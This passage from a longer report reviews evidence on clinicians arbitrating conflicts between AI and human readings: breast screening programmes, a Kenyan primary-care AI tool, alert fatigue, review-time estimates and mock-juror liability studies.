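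The same data could support a better test because they record each patient's condition about two weeks after the prediction. Researchers could ask clinicians for their own forecasts, with and without showing them the agents' disagreements, and check which forecasts came true.

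## Breast screening: human arbitration of conflicting readings

Screening programmes in several European countries have two people read each mammogram (breast X-ray) and ask further readers to settle disagreements. In some programmes, an AI system now supplies one of the two readings. Clinicians have therefore had to choose between conflicting readings in thousands of real cases, and biopsies have shown which of the women they recalled had cancer. This is the closest large-scale counterpart to adjudicating between AI agents, but the evidence is indirect because one of the conflicting readings came from a human, not a second AI.

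### From two readings to one decision

Dembrower, Crippa and colleagues (2023), in *Artificial intelligence for breast cancer detection in screening mammography in Sweden*, describe the Swedish procedure.

1. Two radiologists read the images without seeing each other's verdicts. Each marks the examination normal or abnormal.
2. If both mark it normal, the woman gets a normal result.
3. If either marks it abnormal, two radiologists discuss the images and decide whether to recall her for more tests. They need not be the two who made the first readings.
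4. A recalled woman has further imaging. If the suspicion remains, she has a biopsy, and a pathologist makes the diagnosis.

The third step varies by country and centre. In Germany, the two original readers meet at least one head radiologist in a consensus conference. In the UK, some centres arbitrate only cases where the readers disagree, while others arbitrate every case that either reader wants to recall. The arbitration figures below therefore include some cases where both readers agreed.

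A physician reviewing conflicting AI recommendations is in much the same position as these panels. Two readers have assessed the same images independently, a fixed rule identifies conflicts, and someone who can see the images and both readings decides. In screening, the first readings stay on record, whereas most medical multi-agent systems let the agents consult until many of their disagreements disappear.

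### How many cases go to arbitration

In ScreenTrustCAD (Dembrower and colleagues), two radiologists and an AI each read the mammograms of 55,581 women at a Stockholm hospital. If any of the three flagged a case, it went to a consensus discussion, where the radiologists could see the AI's score and markings. The researchers could therefore compare two radiologists with one radiologist plus the AI on the same women.

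Warren, Venton and colleagues (2026), in *Impact of using artificial intelligence as a second reader in breast screening*, used the past records of 45,602 women at two London centres. They replaced the second reader's verdict with that of a Google AI system. Twenty-two readers, working in pairs, then arbitrated the resulting cases and those from the original human readings. Their decisions did not affect the women's care.

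Other programmes kept both human readers and added an AI. Ng, Oberije and colleagues describe this arrangement in Hungary (*Prospective implementation of AI-assisted screen reading to improve early detection*, 2023), and Lehnen, Polenske and colleagues tested it in Germany (*AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening*, 2026).

| Study | Role of the AI | Arbitrated without AI | Arbitrated with AI |
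|---|---|---|---|
| Dembrower and colleagues | Replaces one of two readers | 7.4% | 8.9% |
| Warren and colleagues, centre that arbitrates only differences | Replaces one of two readers | 3.9% | 9.4% |
| Warren and colleagues, centre that arbitrates every recall | Replaces one of two readers | 11.3% | 13.8% |
| Ng and colleagues, live use | Added to two readers | 3.3% | 10.8% |
| Lehnen and colleagues | Added to two readers | 9.1% | 14.7% |

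Arbitration rose everywhere, but by very different amounts. The differences are due partly to local rules, since a centre that already arbitrates every recall has less room for an increase, and partly to the AI's threshold for calling an image suspicious. Ng and colleagues simulated a stricter threshold and found that it would have cut the extra reviews in live use from 1,186 to 457 but missed one of the 11 extra cancers. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* (2026), a systematic review, likewise concludes that AI's effect on recalls appears to depend on the threshold and on how a programme arbitrates, not on the algorithm. A team of language models that recommends treatments in words has no such threshold unless its developers add one.

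### When only the AI raised a flag

The most informative cases are those that only the AI flagged as suspicious. In Aberdeen, senior readers in *Prospective evaluation of artificial intelligence integration into breast cancer screening* (de Vries, Lip and colleagues, 2026) looked again at cases whenever the AI recommended a recall and routine double reading had not. The ScreenTrustCAD and German figures in the table come from subtracting the results of two human readers from those of two readers plus AI.

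| Study | Flags from the AI alone | Dismissed | Recalled | Cancers among those recalled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dembrower and colleagues | 1,898 | 1,811 (95%) | 87 | 19 (22%) |
| de Vries and colleagues | 1,345 | 1,290 (96%) | 55 | 11 (20%) |
| Ng and colleagues, live use | 1,186 | 1,138 (96%) | 48 | 11 (23%) |
| Lehnen and colleagues | 861 | 712 (83%) | 149 | 10 (7%) |

These reviews caught 51 cancers that both human readers had missed or dismissed. In four of the 11 Aberdeen cases, an arbitrator had already decided against a recall before the AI's flag prompted another look. But the reviewers had to check between 86 and 122 flags for each extra cancer they found.

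The worked example used a single figure, $r$, for how often a clinician settles conflicts correctly, but $r$ can be high even when the clinician misses cancers. If the Stockholm panel had dismissed all 1,898 flags unread, it could have been right about as many as 99% of them and would have found none of the 19 extra cancers. Adjudication, like reliance on a single AI, should therefore be measured with separate figures for correct adherence and corrective override.

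Panels also seem to have trusted the AI less than they trusted a colleague. According to AuntMinnie's *Do radiologists trust mammography AI software?*, which covers a later analysis of ScreenTrustCAD, the panel recalled 4.6% of women flagged only by the AI and 14.2% of those flagged only by one radiologist. Among the women recalled, 22% of those flagged by the AI had cancer, compared with 3.4% of those flagged by a radiologist. These rates imply that about 1.0% of all women flagged only by the AI were diagnosed with cancer after recall, compared with 0.5% of those flagged only by one radiologist.

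Dembrower and colleagues suggest that the panel was reluctant to recall women because it knew that two colleagues had already looked at the images and found nothing. Those readings were evidence against cancer, so some reluctance was reasonable. The high share of cancers among the few women recalled suggests that the panel may have been too reluctant, but doesn't prove it, because that figure doesn't show how many of the women who were not recalled had cancer.

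### The German safety net

In PRAIM, a study of 461,818 women at 12 German screening sites, radiologists settled disagreements between their own readings and the AI's. The radiologist read the images first. If she marked them normal but the AI rated them highly suspicious, an alert appeared with the suspicious region outlined, and she either changed her reading or kept it. Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues (2025) call this feature a "safety net" in *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening*.

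Among the 260,739 women in the AI group, the numbers were as follows.

| Stage | Examinations |
|---|---|
| AI score high enough to trigger the safety net | 3,959 |
| Radiologist had read the images as normal and saw the alert | 2,233 |
| Radiologist accepted the alert | 1,077 |
| Woman recalled | 541 |
| Cancer diagnosed | 204 |

Radiologists accepted 48% of the alerts they saw, and about one alert in 11 led to a cancer diagnosis, compared with roughly one in 100 flags raised only by the AI in the other studies. The developers had set the safety net to trigger on only about 1.5% of examinations, so radiologists were not alerted to weaker suspicions. The rates are not fully comparable, because the alert appeared after one human reading, while the other studies counted only flags that neither of two readers had raised. Eisemann and colleagues write that the 204 cancers would otherwise have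 been missed, but the second radiologist might have caught some of them.

After statistical adjustment, screening with the AI found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.7 without it, and recalled slightly fewer women. The share of cases that went to a consensus conference hardly differed (11.3% against 11.1%). PRAIM was not randomised; radiologists chose case by case whether to use the AI software, and some used it mainly for images it had already labelled normal. Eisemann and colleagues corrected for this, and several other methods of analysis supported their result.

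Conflicts in the opposite direction were much less useful. In the AI group, 8,032 cases went to a consensus conference although the AI had labelled the images normal. These led to 1,905 recalls and the detection of 20 cancers, about one for every 400 cases. A display that gave both kinds of conflict equal prominence would have wasted most of the radiologists' attention.

The critics' worry that clinicians check unflagged cases less also applies to the "normal" labels. Radiologists spent a median of 16 seconds on images labelled normal, 30 seconds on unlabelled ones and 99 seconds on those with a safety-net alert. Images labelled normal are presumably easier to read, so the shorter time does not prove carelessness. But Eisemann and colleagues accept that the label may work partly through automation bias, making radiologists less likely to recall a healthy woman. The same bias could make them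 miss a cancer, which only follow-up over several years would reveal.

### Cancers that the panels dismissed

The prospective results above do not include any cancers found later in women whose AI flags the reviewers dismissed. Warren and colleagues could count such cancers because their records covered the 39 months after each screening.

The arbitration panels overruled the AI's recommendation to recall in 2,400 cases. Of these women, 2,307 did not have cancer and 93 (3.9%) did. Doctors had found 13 of the cancers at the original screening, 28 appeared before the next screening, and 52 were found at the next one. If the first 13 are left out, 3.3% of the women whose flags the panels dismissed had a later cancer, about four times the rate for all the women in the study (0.8%). A dismissed flag therefore still indicated a higher risk, and a programme could use it to invite some women back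 sooner.

The table gives the share of cancers for which at least one reading recommended a recall, and the share still recalled after arbitration.

| When doctors found the cancer | Two human readers: before | Two human readers: after | Human and AI: before | Human and AI: after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At that screening | 100% | 92.6% | 99.1% | 92.3% |
| Before the next screening | 15.4% | 5.9% | 32.4% | 8.8% |
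| At the next screening | 12.8% | 5.5% | 34.0% | 8.1% |

Before arbitration, the pair that included the AI had flagged more than twice as many of the later cancers as the pair without it, but most of that lead disappeared after arbitration. Overall detection was 7.8 cancers per 1,000 women with the AI and 7.6 without it, not a significant difference. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* (2026) had simulated the same replacement with the same version of the AI on a larger set of records, and predicted 17.7% more detection. The samples differ, but the contrast suggests that software tests alone are not enough to estimate the value of a conflict display.

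Not all 93 dismissals should be counted as careless. Warren and colleagues compared the AI's markings with the site of the cancer in 84 of these women. In 36, the AI had marked the wrong place, so a panel that examined the marked spot had good reason to dismiss the flag. In 24, it had marked only the cancer, and in most of the rest it had marked the cancer along with other, irrelevant spots. Some of the later cancers may also have been barely visible at the time.

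Unlike the AI, the panels also used earlier mammograms where they were available. In Aberdeen, the senior readers gave "no notable change since the last mammogram" as their reason for 54% of dismissals. Supporters of leaving the decision to a clinician cite this kind of extra information. In London, however, 75% of the women with wrongly dismissed cancers had earlier images, compared with about 50% of all the cases arbitrated with AI. The panels may sometimes have been wrong to take reassurance from an unchanged image.

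The London panels saw boxes around suspicious areas but no explanation or score. Most of the readers said afterwards that they only "somewhat trusted" the AI. Warren and colleagues propose showing the type of finding and the AI's confidence in each box, and telling readers later which women had cancer.

### Reading time once arbitration is counted

Suppose that $n$ people read each mammogram, a share $a$ of cases goes to arbitration, and one arbitration takes $k$ times as much staff time as one reading. The time per woman, measured in readings, is

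$$T = n + ka$$

Replacing one of two readers with AI saves one reading per examination but adds arbitration time equal to $k\,\Delta a$ readings, where $k$ is the time an arbitration takes relative to a reading and $\Delta a$ is the increase in the arbitration rate. The saving disappears only if $k$ reaches $1/\Delta a$. An arbitration would therefore have to take 18 times as long as a reading at the London centre with the larger increase, and 64 times as long in Stockholm.

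Warren and colleagues assume that arbitration takes about five times as long as a single reading, and Dembrower and colleagues consider the same figure. With $k=5$, reading time in Stockholm would fall by 39%. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* reports a simulated fall of 32%. Warren and colleagues report 40%, but their case counts give about 34% with $k=5$, or 31% after including the women whose images the AI could not process, who still need two human readers.

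The reduction in workload also depends on how many arbitrators review each case. De Vries and colleagues modelled a system in which the AI replaced the second reader when it agreed with the first that a woman was healthy, and also flagged cases for extra review. The number of human readings fell by 31% with one arbitrator per extra review, 25% with two and 19% with three.

All of this saving comes from removing a human reader. When AI was added to two human readers, total reading work rose by 4% to 6% in Hungary and by 6% in Aberdeen, though 63% of the extra reviews in Aberdeen took no more than 30 seconds. A hospital physician who treats a patient alone has no second reader for the AI to replace, so showing her conflicting recommendations would add to her work unless it let her skip something else.

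*How much radiologist time can be saved by implementing AI* (2026), a Norwegian study, found that replacing one of two screening readers with AI would have a low to moderate effect on total workload at breast centres. Reading a screening mammogram takes 30 to 60 seconds, and radiologists spend much of their time on other tasks, such as examining women with symptoms.

### The MASAI trial tested something else

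In MASAI, the best-known trial of AI in breast screening, the AI gave each examination a risk score that determined whether one radiologist or two would read it (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026, *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*). It also marked suspicious findings for them, as Lund University explains. The trial did not test the arbitration of conflicts, because the AI gave no independent verdict for a panel to weigh against a human one.

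In the trial, researchers randomly assigned 105,915 Swedish women to AI-supported screening or standard double reading, according to The ASCO Post. HealthDay reports that AI-supported screening detected 80.5% of cancers and standard reading 73.8%, while 98.5% of women without cancer in each group correctly got a negative result. Cancers diagnosed between screenings were 12% less common with AI, although the trial established only that AI-supported screening was no worse on this measure. Interim results had shown a 44% reduction in reading work, according to ecancer.

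MASAI therefore supports using AI in screening, but not displaying conflicts in particular. If anything, it shows that a programme can improve detection and save time by using AI to direct where radiologists look, without a separate step for a panel to settle conflicts between the AI and a human.

A much larger test of AI as a second reader is under way in the UK, involving 700,000 women and 30 screening sites, according to Yesil (2026) in *AI Replaces Second Mammogram Readers in UK Trial*.

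### Why the results may not carry over to other conflicts

A screening panel only has to decide, from one set of images, whether to recall the woman. When it is unsure, it can recall her, and further tests will usually settle the question. Recall causes anxiety and sometimes leads to an unnecessary biopsy, but it is a workable response to doubt. The physician deciding when to restart an anticoagulant has no equivalent option, because both choices carry a serious risk and no test will show which agent was right.

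The radiologists' experience and routine are also unusual. The Stockholm radiologists had a median of 17 years' experience, and the Hungarian radiologists who reviewed the AI's flags each read about 25,000 screening examinations a year. These radiologists followed a set procedure and often decided in pairs. A hospital physician, by contrast, might face a particular kind of conflict between agents a few times a year and have to resolve it alone, between other patients.

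A radiologist and an image-reading AI also make fairly different mistakes. Of the 115 cancers Lehnen and colleagues recorded, the AI found ten that the human readers missed, and missed 13 that they found. Nine of the ten were invasive cancers of a type that tends to be less aggressive, while four of the 13 were triple-negative, an aggressive type. Two agents built on the same language model would probably make more of the same mistakes, so conflicts between them would expose fewer mistakes.

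Finally, cancer is rare among the women screened. In 8,148 of the 8,732 cases that the London panels arbitrated, the woman did not have cancer, so a habit of dismissing flags usually led them to the right decision. The same habit would lead a physician to many wrong decisions in conflicts like the two-to-one splits that Nguyen and colleagues studied, where the dissenting agent was often right.

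## Other clinical deployments: errors caught, alerts ignored and time spent

Breast screening programmes have a panel to settle disagreements. In most hospitals and clinics, clinicians decide alone, in the middle of other work, whether to change their minds when software output conflicts with their judgement. The studies below concern disagreement between clinicians and AI, so they are only indirect evidence on conflicts between AI agents. However, most of them come from daily practice, and one covers five years.

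### How often clinicians reject the AI's answer

*Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology* (Goldsmith-Pinkham, Tan and Zentefis, 2026) studied 389 radiologists in an American hospital system before and after it introduced an AI that checks CT scans for pulmonary embolism, a blood clot that blocks an artery in the lungs. When the AI detects a clot, it moves the scan to the top of the radiologist's list and displays the suspicious image with a heat map.

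In the first year, radiologists rejected about 30% of the AI's positive findings. By the second year they rejected about 12%, and the rate then levelled off. Throughout, radiologists diagnosed a clot in 2% to 3% of the scans where the AI found none.

The radiologists may have learned that the AI's positive findings were usually right, or they may have developed automation bias. Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues consider both explanations but cannot choose between them, because they had no independent check on which scans contained a clot. Either way, a hospital that tested a conflict display for only a few months might see radiologists resist the AI far more than they would later. Even after five years, some radiologists rejected about half of the AI's positive findings, while others rejected almost none.

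Some patients had another scan within 30 days of a radiologist diagnosing a clot that the AI had not detected. In 54% of these cases, the radiologist and the AI agreed that the repeat scan showed no clot. The first diagnosis may have been wrong, or treatment may have dissolved the clot between scans.

There was more disagreement over heart scans. In stress echocardiography, a cardiologist compares ultrasound images of the heart at rest and under stress to look for signs of narrowed arteries. *Alignment Between Cardiologists and AI-Driven Diagnostic Systems* (Mahdavi, White and colleagues, 2026) compared cardiologists' readings with an AI's for 854 participants in a UK trial.

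| Cardiologist's reading | AI: high risk | AI: low risk | AI rejected the images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disease suspected | 38 | 77 | 38 |
| No disease suspected | 36 | 474 | 181 |
| Inconclusive | 0 | 7 | 3 |

The cardiologist and the AI agreed in 512 cases, which is 60% of the total but 82% of the 625 cases in which both gave a definite reading. In most of the 512, both judged the heart healthy. Both suspected disease in only 38 of the 151 cases where at least one of them did.

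Disagreement was more common in patients who already had coronary artery disease (28%, against 16% of the others). This fits the claim that disagreement is a sign of a complicated case. Disagreement does not show who was right, so the AI could have caught missed diagnoses or raised false alarms in the 36 patients whom only it rated as high risk.

Mahdavi and colleagues also asked 61 consultant cardiologists what they would do if an AI tool contradicted their diagnosis. Most described the AI's output as advice. They would stay confident in their own judgement and seek confirmation from another test, a second look at the data or a colleague. On average, they wanted to be 65% to 69% sure of their own diagnosis before disregarding the AI.

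Respondents were saying what they intended to do, and they may act differently in practice. In the experiment by Chanda and colleagues, physicians gave up a correct answer about a third of the time when the AI contradicted it. Doing another heart scan, as the cardiologists plan, also takes far longer than reading the AI's report.

### Who was right in the most severe disagreements

Some patients with chronic illnesses measure their blood pressure, oxygen level or weight at home, and clinicians have to pick out the readings that need action. *From Days to Minutes* (Kim, Kung and colleagues, 2026) tested an AI agent that sorts these readings into four levels, from "not an issue" to "emergency". The agent and six clinicians graded 500 past readings, with three of the clinicians grading each one. At least two of the three chose the same level for 467 readings. The agent rated 105 of these as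 more urgent than the majority did, and 38 as less urgent.

Two physicians then re-examined the 17 readings that the agent had placed at least two levels higher. One agreed with the agent's escalation in 15 cases (88%) and the other in 16 (94%). One case involved an 87-year-old woman who had come home from hospital a day earlier and gained more than 5 kg in about two days, which suggested fluid retention. The majority had called her weight "not an issue", but the agent rated it urgent and both reviewers judged it at least urgent.

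The sample is highly selected. The physicians re-examined only 17 of the 143 disagreements, and in all 17 the agent had rated the reading as more urgent. They did not re-examine the 38 readings that the agent had rated as less urgent, where a mistake by the agent could leave a sick patient without help.

The term "backed" is also generous. The reviewers chose the agent's level or a higher one in only seven cases (41%) and 11 cases (65%). In the other cases counted as support, they chose a level between the agent's and the majority's. They could also read the agent's reasoning, which the original clinicians had not seen, and it may have swayed them. All the researchers worked for the company that developed the agent. The result is a reason to recheck a case when an AI assigns it a much higher level than the clinicians do, but it does not show that the agent is right nine times out of ten.

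The clinicians were also an inconsistent standard. Two clinicians grading the same reading agreed only 60% of the time, and a clinician who graded a reading again repeated the original grade 76% of the time on average. How a hospital settles a conflict could therefore depend on which clinician receives it.

### Errors and outcomes with an AI that checks the plan during the visit

Penda Health runs primary care clinics in and around Nairobi. Clinical officers, who have three years of training and a supervised internship, see most patients. Penda's tool, AI Consult, uses OpenAI's GPT-4o to check officers' notes as they write them. A green tick means no concern, and a yellow bell marks advice that officers can open or ignore. A red warning pops up, and officers must acknowledge it before continuing, but they can keep their plan.

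Michigan Public (2026) describes an officer who credits the tool with helping her notice an infant's heart murmur. "That child would have just gone home," she said. A specialist confirmed a heart defect.

Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues (2025), in *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care*, studied 39,849 visits at 15 clinics. Penda randomly gave half the clinicians access to the AI tool, and independent physicians rated a sample of the visits without knowing which clinicians had used it. Clinicians with the tool made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors, or about one fewer treatment error in every 14 visits.

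The physicians rated written notes, and clinicians with the tool wrote longer ones, so better record-keeping may explain part of the gain. Pairs of raters often disagreed about whether a visit contained an error. OpenAI funded the study and took part in the analysis.

*Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026), a later trial, tested whether patients did better when clinicians used AI Consult. It randomly assigned 103 clinical officers to work with or without the tool and enrolled 9,691 patients. Treatment failed within 14 days for 2.2% of patients in the AI group and 2.0% in the other. After adjustment for differences between clinics and clinicians, the odds of failure were 23% lower with the AI, but the difference was not statistically significant (95% confidence interval for the odds ratio 0.55 to 1.08).

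The trial's estimate ranges from 13 fewer failures per 1,000 patients to one more. A large benefit is therefore unlikely, but the trial cannot rule out a modest one, partly because failures were rarer than the researchers expected. Experts again rated the diagnoses and treatment plans in the AI group's notes as better, but fewer errors in the notes have not yet led to a measurable improvement in patients' health.

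Korom and colleagues also measured how many errors remained when the tool raised no concern. The table shows the share of visits with an error, grouped by the last colour the tool gave for the diagnosis or treatment.

| Last colour | Diagnostic error | Treatment error |
|---|---|---|
| Red | 46% | 68% |
| Yellow | 35% | 54% |
| Green | 21% | 34% |

The colours did sort visits by risk, which supports using flags to direct attention. But physicians found a treatment error in a third of the visits with a green tick for treatment, the kind of unflagged case that critics worry about.

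### Warnings that clinicians do not heed

In an earlier version of AI Consult, clinicians had to click a button to get advice. *Mixed-methods evaluation of clinician experiences and adoption patterns* (Obong’o, Njenga and colleagues, 2026) found that clinicians used it in 4% of visits at first and 47% eight months later. They often skipped it when a case seemed familiar. A conflict display that clinicians have to open would have the same weakness, because a clinician who is confidently wrong sees no reason to open it.

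Agweyu, Mwanik and colleagues (2026), in *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system*, reviewed 1,469 records from that version. Clinicians left their notes unchanged in 62% of them. The tool gave harmful advice in 115 cases, and that advice appeared in the final notes in 67 of them. Clinicians kept the other 42% out of their notes, close to the 40% catch rate in the worked example. But some may have ignored the advice without noticing the error, so the figure probably overstates how many errors they noticed. In another 118 cases, the final notes no longer contained a risk that had been in the clinician's first version.

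In the first weeks of the study by Korom and colleagues, 35% to 40% of visits ended with an unresolved red warning, whether or not the clinician could see the automatic warnings. Penda then coached clinicians and told each of them how often they left warnings unresolved compared with their colleagues. The share of visits ending with an unresolved red warning fell to 20% among clinicians who saw the warnings and stayed at 40% among those who did not. The reductions in diagnostic and treatment errors became statistically significant only after this coaching began.

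The later trial added no incentives to use the tool. Experts reviewed 1,000 red warnings from the trial and rated 92% of them mostly or definitely safe and appropriate. Clinicians followed the advice fully in 19.5% of cases, partly in 57.3% and not at all in 23.2%. The experts considered the clinician's response justified in only 28% of cases.

Managers who rank clinicians by their number of unresolved warnings give them a reason to follow bad warnings too. The experts rated 4.2% of the red warnings as unsafe or inappropriate to some degree.

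Clinicians ignore older kinds of alert far more often. *Using shared clinical decision support to reduce adverse drug events* (2025) cites research in which clinicians overrode 49% to 96% of drug interaction warnings, depending on the health system, with a median of 87%. A common explanation is *alert fatigue*, a decline in attention caused by too many alerts.

Clinicians at one medical centre described in the same review received an average of 48 alerts per admission, 92% of them clinically insignificant. A clinician who dismissed all 48 would be right about 44 times and would save a few seconds each time. Dismissing alerts can then become a habit, as *Identifying false-positive drug allergy alerts based on drug tolerance assertions* (2026) explains, and she may dismiss the four or so significant alerts without reading them. The centre withdrew the system and redesigned it to produce 75%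 fewer alerts.

Clinicians who receive more alerts may also think less about each one. *Integrating clinical decision support systems, nursing vigilance, and physician prescribing patterns* (2026) cites a study of British nurses in which those who received more than 20 alerts per shift reported less vigilance and more overrides than those who received fewer than ten. These results are self-reported, and the nurses with more alerts may also have had busier shifts.

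But a high override rate does not prove fatigue. *Hospital Digital Transformation, Nursing Data Burden, and Leadership and Governance Capacity* (2026) points out that a clinician may override an alert because it is a duplicate or she knows of an exception. *Experiences of Alert Fatigue and Its Contributing Factors in Hospitals* (2026) notes that researchers have mostly inferred fatigue from overrides and response times. It would be better evidence of fatigue if clinicians became less likely to respond to alerts that warrant a response.

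Fatigue with conflicts between agents would be harder to detect. If the display recommends neither answer, the physician cannot dismiss it and carry on, but she can start siding with the cardiology agent every time. The hospital's records would show every conflict as settled, and an override rate would not reveal that she had stopped reading them.

### How much time disagreement takes

Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues suggest that the lung-clot AI made radiologists more productive, perhaps by reducing their cognitive load. They inferred this possible reduction from three other results and did not measure cognitive load, for example with the NASA-TLX questionnaire.

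| Measure | Before the AI | With the AI |
|---|---|---|
| Average time from scan order to diagnosis | 3.57 hours | 3.72 hours |
| Average lung-clot scans per radiologist per month | 5.3 | 10.4 |
| Patient mortality | – | Roughly unchanged |

The first measure, which Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues also call reading time, includes the waits for the scan and for a radiologist, so it could stay the same even if the reading itself became much faster or slower. The number of scans per radiologist nearly doubled, but the researchers acknowledge that staffing changes or a general rise in scanning could explain this. The hospital system's monthly number of these scans had been rising since 2013, six years before it introduced the AI. Ten scans a month are also a small part of most radiologists' work, so the figure is weak evidence about their total workload.

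The typical radiologist had already opened the scan before almost every AI alert arrived, so faster triage is not a convincing explanation either. The mortality result is reassuring, but it comes from comparing two periods and cannot isolate the AI's effect.

The two Penda studies found different effects on visit length. In the study by Korom and colleagues, the median visit took 16.4 minutes with AI Consult and 13.0 without it, and the gap was widest in visits where the tool ran many checks. In the trial by Agweyu and colleagues, the median was 11 minutes in both groups. The results differ possibly because Penda was pressing clinicians to resolve warnings during the first study but not the second. If so, the extra time comes mainly from acting on the warnings, and clinicians can avoid it by ignoring them.

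Longer-term effects are largely unknown. Strong and colleagues found that studies of clinicians working with AI usually measure short-term performance on a task. Such studies cannot show whether months of extra reviewing contribute to burnout.

This rough estimate of the time conflict flags might add to a working day assumes that a clinician handles 100 cases a day and reviews every flagged conflict. The review times in the table are also assumptions. Half a minute is slightly longer than clinicians in the remote-monitoring study typically took to grade a reading from a prepared summary. Three minutes is close to the extra time per visit in the first Penda study, and ten minutes would allow time to search the records or call a colleague.

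| Review time per conflict | 5% of cases flagged | 20% of cases flagged |
|---|---|---|
| 30 seconds | 2.5 minutes | 10 minutes |
| 3 minutes | 15 minutes | 1 hour |
| 10 minutes | 50 minutes | 3 hours 20 minutes |

These figures leave out further tests and the time it takes to return to interrupted work. Both flag rates are plausible. Radiologists disagreed with the AI on 3.3% of lung scans, and cardiologists disagreed with the AI on 18% of the heart scans that both could read. In Nguyen and colleagues' tests, agents disagreed on 10% to 59% of exam questions before consulting one another.

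Someone who reads scans or home measurements could realistically handle 100 cases a day, but a clinician who sees patients could not, since 100 visits of 11 minutes each would take about 18 hours. If a clinician saw 30 patients a day and 20% of cases needed a three-minute review, the six reviews would add 18 minutes to the day.

The worked example, with the same assumptions as before, also gives the time spent per error removed. If the clinician takes $t$ minutes per conflict and settles a share $r$ correctly, then compared with accepting one model's answers unread, each error removed costs her

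$$\frac{t}{r-0.5}\ \text{minutes}$$

At three minutes per conflict, a reviewer spends 10 minutes for each error she removes if she settles 80% of conflicts correctly, and 30 minutes if she settles 60% correctly. Alert fatigue would bring her closer to 60%. Suppose she settles 80% correctly when she gets five conflicts a day, but only 60% when she gets 20. Five conflicts would take 15 minutes and remove 1.5 errors on average, while 20 would take an hour and remove two. The extra 45 minutes a day would prevent one more error every two days.

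## Liability, regulation and professional positions

Settling a conflict between AI agents takes time and also leaves a record that a patient's lawyer could use. If the physician restarts the anticoagulant and the woman bleeds again, the hospital's files will show that the gastroenterology agent advised waiting. If the physician waits and the woman has a stroke, the files will show that the cardiology agent advised restarting. A physician who receives only one AI recommendation can follow it and have no contrary AI advice on file, but a physician who receives two conflicting ones will have gone against at least one of them whatever she decides.

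Patients sue after something has gone wrong, so the advice a clinician rejected may look right in hindsight even if the evidence at the time favoured neither AI agent. If the system merged the agents' outputs into one recommendation, its logs would still show the conflict. The clinician could argue that she never saw the conflicting advice, and the court might then ask why the hospital or the developer had hidden it.

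### What mock jurors decide

Bettelheim reported for the news site Axios in November 2026 that mock jurors were harsher on radiologists who had disagreed with an AI (*Doctors who disagree with AI could face legal jeopardy*). The study had appeared in *NEJM AI* in June 2025. Michael Bernstein and his colleagues gave more than 1,300 members of the public two invented lawsuits, one about a radiologist who had missed a brain bleed and the other about one who had missed a lung cancer (Brown University, *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds*, 2025).

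The researchers randomly assigned participants to one of five versions. One had no AI. In the others, an AI had either found the abnormality or missed it too, and some participants also learned how often the AI made mistakes. The published figures for the brain bleed are as follows.

| What participants learned | Sided with the patient |
|---|---|
| No AI | 56% |
| AI also missed the bleed | 50% |
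| AI also missed it, and how often its negative results are wrong | About 33% |
| AI found the bleed | 72.9% |

In the lung cancer case, 78.7% of jurors sided with the patient when the AI had found the cancer. Bettelheim adds that fewer jurors ruled against the physician when they knew the AI's error rate. A hospital that recorded how often each of its AI agents had been right could therefore help its physicians in court as well as in clinical care.

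An AI that contradicted the radiologist raised her chance of losing the case by about 17 percentage points, while one that agreed with her lowered it by about six. Nobody has tested whether these effects add up, but if they do, a radiologist with one AI agreeing and another contradicting her would lose about 67% of such cases, more than if she had used no AI.

Earlier experiments concerned treatment. Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer (2021), in *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?*, recruited 2,000 American adults and analysed the answers of 1,356 who passed the study's checks. Participants read about a woman with ovarian cancer whose physician gave her either the standard dose of a chemotherapy drug or five times as much. An AI had recommended one of the two doses, and the treatment harmed her in every version. They rated whether a reasonable physician could have made that decision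 on a scale from 1 to 7.

*How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability* (Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues, 2026) repeated the experiment with 1,202 American adults, 1,358 German adults and 248 German physicians. The study included physicians because German courts rely heavily on court-appointed medical experts and have no lay juries for such cases. In the table, a higher rating means a lower risk of liability.

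| Dose given | Dose the AI recommended | US adults, 2020 | US adults, 2023 | German adults | German physicians |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Standard | 5.77 | 5.45 | 5.24 | 6.03 |
| Standard | Nonstandard | 4.55 | 5.03 | 4.94 | 5.79 |
| Nonstandard | Nonstandard | 5.09 | 5.16 | 4.80 | 6.07 |
| Nonstandard | Standard | 3.87 | 4.74 | 4.73 | 5.31 |

(The article prints the German physicians' 6.07 as 60.07, an obvious misprint.)

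In 2020, Americans rated a treatment 1.22 points more reasonable when the AI had recommended it than when the AI had recommended the other dose. This difference was the same for standard and nonstandard doses, but by 2023 it had shrunk to 0.42 points. German physicians rated the treatment significantly more reasonable with the AI's support only when the dose was nonstandard, while German adults did so only when it was standard.

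When two AI agents conflict, one supports the physician's choice and the other opposes it. The effects on jurors might cancel, and jurors would then consider which treatment was standard care. That would protect a physician who chose the standard dose of a drug, but it would help less in the anticoagulant case, because the American guideline makes no recommendation on when to restart. These experiments had no condition without AI, so they can't show whether support from an AI protects physicians more than opposition harms them.

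None of the liability experiments involved two AIs that disagreed. Participants read short summaries, without the expert testimony and deliberation of a real jury trial. Tobia and colleagues note that most malpractice suits settle, although expectations about what a jury would decide influence the terms.

Jurors may also shift an AI's share of the blame onto its user, who in a hospital would be the physician. *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?* (2026) asked mock jurors about accidents outside medicine, such as an AI system losing data. A third blamed the AI to some degree. When these jurors learned that an AI cannot legally bear fault, they often moved that blame to the victim and the user.

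The head of the largest physician-owned malpractice insurer in the United States reports almost no AI-related lawsuits so far (KevinMD, *Why AI has outpaced medical malpractice law*, 2026). *Doctors want liability shield from AI mistakes* (Bettelheim, 2026) describes a wrongful-death case in Alabama over software that screens for heart abnormalities. The developer escaped liability because its licence left final medical decisions to doctors. A developer whose system leaves the choice between conflicting agents to the physician could make the same argument, so showing physicians these conflicts may protect the developer more than the physician.

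### Clinicians' worries about recorded disagreement

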